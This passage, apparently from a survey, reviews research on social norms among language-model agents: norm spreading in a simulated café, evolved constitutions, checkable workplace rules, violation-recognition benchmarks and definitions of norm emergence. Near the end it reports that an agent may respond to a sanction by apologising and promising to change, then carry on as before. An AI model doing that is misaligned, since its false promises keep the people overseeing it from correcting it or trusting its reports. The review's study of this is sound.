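Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, built CRSEC, which to their knowledge was the first normative architecture for such agents. The letters stand for creation and representation, spreading, evaluation, and compliance. Each agent has a database of personal norms. An entry consists of a sentence, an importance score from 1 to 100, a type, and two flags that show whether the norm is active and valid. A descriptive norm records what people usually do, and an injunctive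 norm what they ought to do. Norms then spread as follows:

1. A few agents, the "norm entrepreneurs", start with norms that a language model writes to suit their character descriptions.
2. An agent that sees someone break one of its norms may start a conversation about it. Entrepreneurs always do, while ordinary agents decide according to their own descriptions.
3. The listener looks for norms in the conversation, and also in its thoughts about what it has observed.
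4. The listener checks each candidate. The norm must match the conversation or thought it came from, be new, have the right type, and not conflict with a norm the agent already holds.
5. Norms that pass go into the prompts that generate the agent's plans and actions.

The model merges related norms into general ones when the importance scores in a database add up to more than a threshold. Ren and colleagues took the idea of merging norms from Morales's work on synthesis.

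The experiments tested CRSEC with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten agents, including three entrepreneurs, in a café in the simulated town of Smallville. Each of the five runs covered two simulated days, took about a week and cost more than $500. All three entrepreneurs favoured "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public", while the ordinary agents were divided. Both norms emerged in every run, and by the end of the second day all the agents had adopted and followed them. Conflicts rose at first, then almost vanished. "Tipping after meals" also emerged every time, but more slowly. Five agents, including two of the three entrepreneurs, had started in favour of tipping, and five against.

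One agent, Carlos, was a habitual smoker. When another customer objected at nine in the morning, he apologised and put out his cigarette, but twelve minutes later he was smoking in the café again. An entrepreneur then told him that smoking inside was prohibited, and at 9:17 the norm entered his database. The next day he obeyed it and reminded someone else to do the same.

The fourth step makes this unanimity less surprising, because it compares a new norm with the agent's existing norms but not with its goals or preferences. Ordinary agents start with no norms, so the first one they hear on a subject has nothing to conflict with, and once accepted it can block an opposing norm. Carlos's description was part of the prompt for his later actions, so his liking for cigarettes could influence them, but it did not affect whether he accepted the norm. In Lopez y Lopez's architecture, by contrast,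 an agent weighs a norm against its goals before adopting it. The experiment shows that norms can spread through conversation among agents that accept most of what they hear.

Thirty people each watched a replay of one agent's two days and rated the model's outputs, giving an average of 5.63 out of 7. They noticed that most norms had an importance between 80 and 100. The importance score therefore hardly distinguishes vital norms from trivial ones, and whether the threshold for merging is reached depends mostly on the number of norms.

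### Evolving a written constitution

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) start with an objective and search for rules that achieve it, whereas CRSEC has no overall objective for judging the norms that emerge. They use a language model to rewrite the rules, while the genetic algorithm in the tax society could only adjust the parameters of existing norms.

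Their society has two teams of three agents on a 6 × 6 grid. One team collects wood for a shelter, and the other collects stone and gems for a market. In each of 40 turns, an agent can do one thing, such as move, gather, deposit, send a message, attack or steal. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least. The welfare score is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is productivity, the completed share of the two projects, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C is the frequency of attacks and thefts. The Overseer always eliminates four of the six agents, so V cannot exceed a third and S cannot exceed 0.6.

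A constitution is a list of rules in plain English, each with a priority. The search starts from one that tells agents to sabotage their opponents and hoard resources. At each iteration, the model GPT-OSS-120B receives a constitution and its results and writes a new version, which the program scores in two simulations. Three populations of ten constitutions evolve separately and exchange their best members every five iterations, so that a population stuck with poor rules can get better ones from outside. After 30 iterations, Kumar and colleagues compared the winner with three other constitutions over ten runs each:

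| Constitution | S | Productivity | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 123% is over the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules. Over Claude's rules the gain is 67%.

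The first of the seven winning rules, "Deposit First", requires an agent carrying something its team needs to deposit it at once. Another allows an agent to broadcast only from a tile with at least two needed resources. In one run under these rules, the agents sent three messages in 40 turns, all about the same pile of stone. Under the rule to be honest, an agent holding wood used its turn to announce where it had found the wood. Kumar and colleagues explain that agents with the same specific rules can predict one another and have less need to talk. But sending a message also takes a whole turn in this game, so silence would be less of an advantage if agents could talk and work at the same time.

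The comparison with Claude is not quite fair. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print explains the game without mentioning S or its weights. The prompt also sets a carrying limit of one resource, while the paper's specification sets no limit. The evolving model received scores for each constitution it revised, along with hints to consider whether the rules were specific enough, whether they were in the best order and whether agents were wasting turns. The winning constitution is strong on these points. The experiment is better evidence that repeated trials with feedback help than that a model is limited in what it can write in one attempt.

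The productivity figures are also doubtful. According to the specification, an agent gathers one unit per turn. With the eliminations, the six agents have 180 turns in total, but the two projects need 300 units, so the projects could not have reached 91%. By the paper's count of actions, agents still gathered more often under the evolved rules, 15.3 times each against 8.5 under "helpful, harmless and honest", so the ranking is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

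S would be a narrow measure of welfare even if the figures were correct. Kumar and colleagues included V to protect the worst-off, but all three constitutions that avoided collapse ended with two survivors, because no rule can stop the Overseer. Their scores differ almost entirely because of productivity. The winning rules mention wood, stone, gems and the Overseer by name, and nobody has tested them in another environment.

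### Rules that depend on records nobody keeps

Even a specific rule is of little use if nobody can tell whether people have followed it. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026) address this problem for workplace rules and similar policies in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*. Their method starts from a management goal, a description of the organisation's roles, places and actions, and a list of the records it keeps.

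In one example, a restaurant wants to coordinate its shifts and audit when staff arrive and leave. A language model prompted directly wrote a fluent rule that relied on timestamps in "the designated attendance system". The restaurant has no such system, only a check-in log, a check-out log and a movement log, so neither a manager enforcing the rule nor a waiter accused of lateness would have the timestamps it relies on. Earlier work on imperfect monitors replaced an ideal norm with one the monitor could check, whereas Kong and colleagues look for a checkable rule from the start.

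Their program, GNRS-Search, divides a rule into five slots:

| Slot | In the restaurant |
|---|---|
| Scope | Waiters, cooks and the duty manager |
| Trigger | Start of a shift, with a 15-minute window, and end of a shift |
| Norm | Check in and check out |
| Evidence | Movement, check-in and check-out logs |
| Procedure | The manager reviews the records and can correct them |

The candidates for each slot come from templates, the organisation's vocabulary, its records and a language model. A filter discards the model's suggestions if they refer to things the organisation lacks. The program then tries 200 changes, such as replacing vague evidence with a named log, and scores each resulting rule. It keeps every change that raises the score, and keeps a change that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d/0.08), which is 37% for a drop of 0.08 and 5% for a drop of 0.24. Accepting some lower-scoring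 changes lets the search move away from a rule that no single change would improve. Finally, the program turns the slots into prose, and a check rejects any rewording that omits the evidence.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on 88 goals, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. GPT-5.1 graded the rules on specificity, executability, fluency, readability and faithfulness to the goal. A separate automatic check tested whether the organisation's records supported enough of the rule:

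| Method | Average grade | Passed the automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.8% | 0% |
| Prompting with a list of the records | 59.9% | 0% |
| GNRS-Search without the model's suggestions | 67.2% | 77.3% |
| Full GNRS-Search | 81.0% | 51.1% |

The printed prompt for direct prompting does not list the restaurant's records, so that model had to guess which ones the restaurant kept. The model in the second row had the list and still failed the check every time. Its grade is low partly because it had to answer with structured data instead of prose.

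The last two rows show that the language model's suggestions make rules fuller and more readable but add details that the records support only indirectly. The full method's restaurant rule named the right logs but narrowly failed the check. The problem remains with a stronger model. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rules, direct prompting got a higher grade than GNRS-Search (84.1% against 81.5%), but the rules from direct prompting never passed the check.

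Three human annotators, who did not know which method had produced each rule, gave GNRS-Search an average of 4.20 out of 5 and direct prompting 3.44. Their scores correlated well with GPT-5.1's (0.77). In an audit of 48 tasks, annotators judged 75.0% of the full method's rules executable, and 81.3% of those written without the model's suggestions. The automatic check agreed with the annotators on only 64% of tasks, so its pass rates are rough estimates.

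The grades may also give evidence too little weight. When Kong and colleagues replaced the candidates for the norm slot with ones from unrelated goals, the average grade fell by 4.7 points, but doing the same to the evidence slot lowered it by only 1.2. They suggest that a rule can often turn out well despite poor evidence candidates if its duties are right. The grader may also be missing unsuitable evidence, which the method is supposed to prevent. The method depends on an accurate description of the organisation, and errors in that description lowered the grade by 9.7 points. If a restaurant has a check-in log that nobody fills in, GNRS-Search could still produce a rule that relies on it.

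### Recognising a violation

Agents that enforce written norms must recognise violations in what they read or see. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this ability in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL (72B), Intern-VL3 (14B) and LLaMa-4 Maverick. The test used 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, queueing in turn, being punctual and giving up a seat to an elderly person. In some versions the character obeys the norm and may be praised for it. In others the character breaks the norm, and a bystander ignores it, gently advises the character or scolds them. In the most complex version, a bystander also punishes others for failing to object, which involves a metanorm (a norm about enforcing norms).

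The models answered eight questions about each story. On average they were right 95.3% of the time for text and 83.6% for comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.8% and 92.5%, and LLaMa-4 Maverick worst, with 92% and 76.7%. The metanorm stories were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75%.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Six of the eight questions are yes-or-no, and the right answer is usually no, so a program that always answered "no" would get 69% of those right. The five norms are also familiar ones that will have appeared many times in the models' training text. Newer models may do better on such stories, but handling a community with unusual rules is a different problem.

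### Learning a norm that nobody states

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, created communities with 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". A newcomer and two established agents discuss difficult exam questions. The established agents share their reasoning if the newcomer's message follows the norm, and otherwise reply "No response." They don't tell the newcomer what it did wrong, so it has to work out the norm itself. It mostly observes at first, then takes part more and more over 50 questions.

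The newcomer ran on Gemma 3 4B and the established agents on GPT-5 Nano. A memory of past discussions was not enough for a newcomer to learn the norms, even in a version that used Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a module that studies earlier messages and edits the newcomer's draft. Averaged over four designs of the module, the newcomer followed the norm 68.5% of the time when the module used Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 Nano. It most often followed norms that required only a small insertion, such as an emoji (61% of the time). It followed norms that required an exact number of something, such as using the word "true" twice, only 17% of the time.

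The best design on average edited the draft to resemble the other agents' messages, without trying to state a rule. In the next experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual established agents habits that were not part of the norm, and the modules copied these too. Designs that tried to state the rule made the same mistake. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

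Copying everything is sensible when it has no drawback, since it gains the newcomer access to the discussion. To give copying a drawback, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents habits that take many words, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer and its module were told about the limit, but with Gemma 4 31B both norm-following and accuracy on the exam questions fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but studies have found that they do so less when copying has a drawback.

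A newcomer could distinguish the norm from habits by checking which behavior all the established agents shared. It could also drop one habit at a time and see whether it still got replies. Until agents can do this reliably, an operator should state the norms that matter instead of expecting newcomers to infer them.

### When the mechanism is unknown

Even when an agent follows a norm, its behaviour may not reveal why. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that this makes older definitions of norm emergence unsuitable for language models. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems usually hold that a norm has emerged once a certain share of agents has adopted it through a specified mechanism, such as learning or punishment. The required share varies from 35% to 100%. This definition was reasonable when researchers built the agents and knew how they worked, but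 a language model's internal mechanisms may be unknown. Anagnou and Salge also object that researchers using architectures like CRSEC study "the norms we put in", not those that models would form among themselves.

Carlos, for example, may have stopped smoking because the norm was now in his prompt, or because GPT's training had already given it a bias against smoking indoors. The designer of a BDI agent could inspect its goals and plans to find out why it complied. The cause matters because models can behave differently under the same rules. In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge review, agents decided how much to give one another, and the more successful strategies influenced the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o.

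Anagnou and Salge propose a definition that depends only on behaviour. A group has a norm if it passes three tests:

1. The agents' behaviour becomes more alike.
2. The agents maintain this behaviour by affecting things that matter to one another. If they lose the means to do so, the behaviour disappears, unless they have already internalised it.
3. Repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different behaviours.

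The cars in the evolutionary junction game pass the third test, since they could settle on giving way to either side. The café norms would fail it on the evidence so far, because all five runs ended with the same three norms. Population size can affect the result. When pairs of language-model agents earn points for choosing the same word, small populations may settle on different words in different runs. Above a certain size, populations that reach agreement settle on the same word in every run. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

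The third test suits conventions better than prescriptions. If a café owner bans smoking, the ban is a norm even if every other owner would have done the same. The objection therefore applies to claims that norms emerged spontaneously in CRSEC, but not to giving agents written norms. An operator who writes norms for agents mainly needs to know whether they will comply.

The unknown mechanism is a problem for that operator too. Calculating a deterrent fine assumes that the agent loses something it cares about, and nobody can check this by looking inside a language model. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before, as Carlos did at first. The operator should therefore measure agents' behaviour rather than rely on their promises, and vary the sanction to see whether that behaviour changes, though the results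 may not hold for a different model.

Another approach keeps part of the agent's mechanism explicit. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose agents with BDI-style beliefs, goals and plans that call on a language model for tasks such as writing code. Each norm records the two parties, a condition and what must follow. The agent would check its goals, plans and actions against its norms. It would reject or revise a goal that required storing protected data, discard a plan that put secret access keys in the code, and remove users' addresses if an action had logged them by accident. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the agents but have not yet tested the normative reasoning.

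Such records still require interpretation. One of their norms requires a test for "privacy leaks", and something has to decide what counts as a leak. But the operator can see which norm applied and which goal or plan it blocked, which is difficult when the norm is only a sentence in a prompt. They are worth the extra work when a violation could do serious harm and would show up in the system's records. A sentence is more practical for a norm such as "be quiet in public", which covers too many situations to list in advance.
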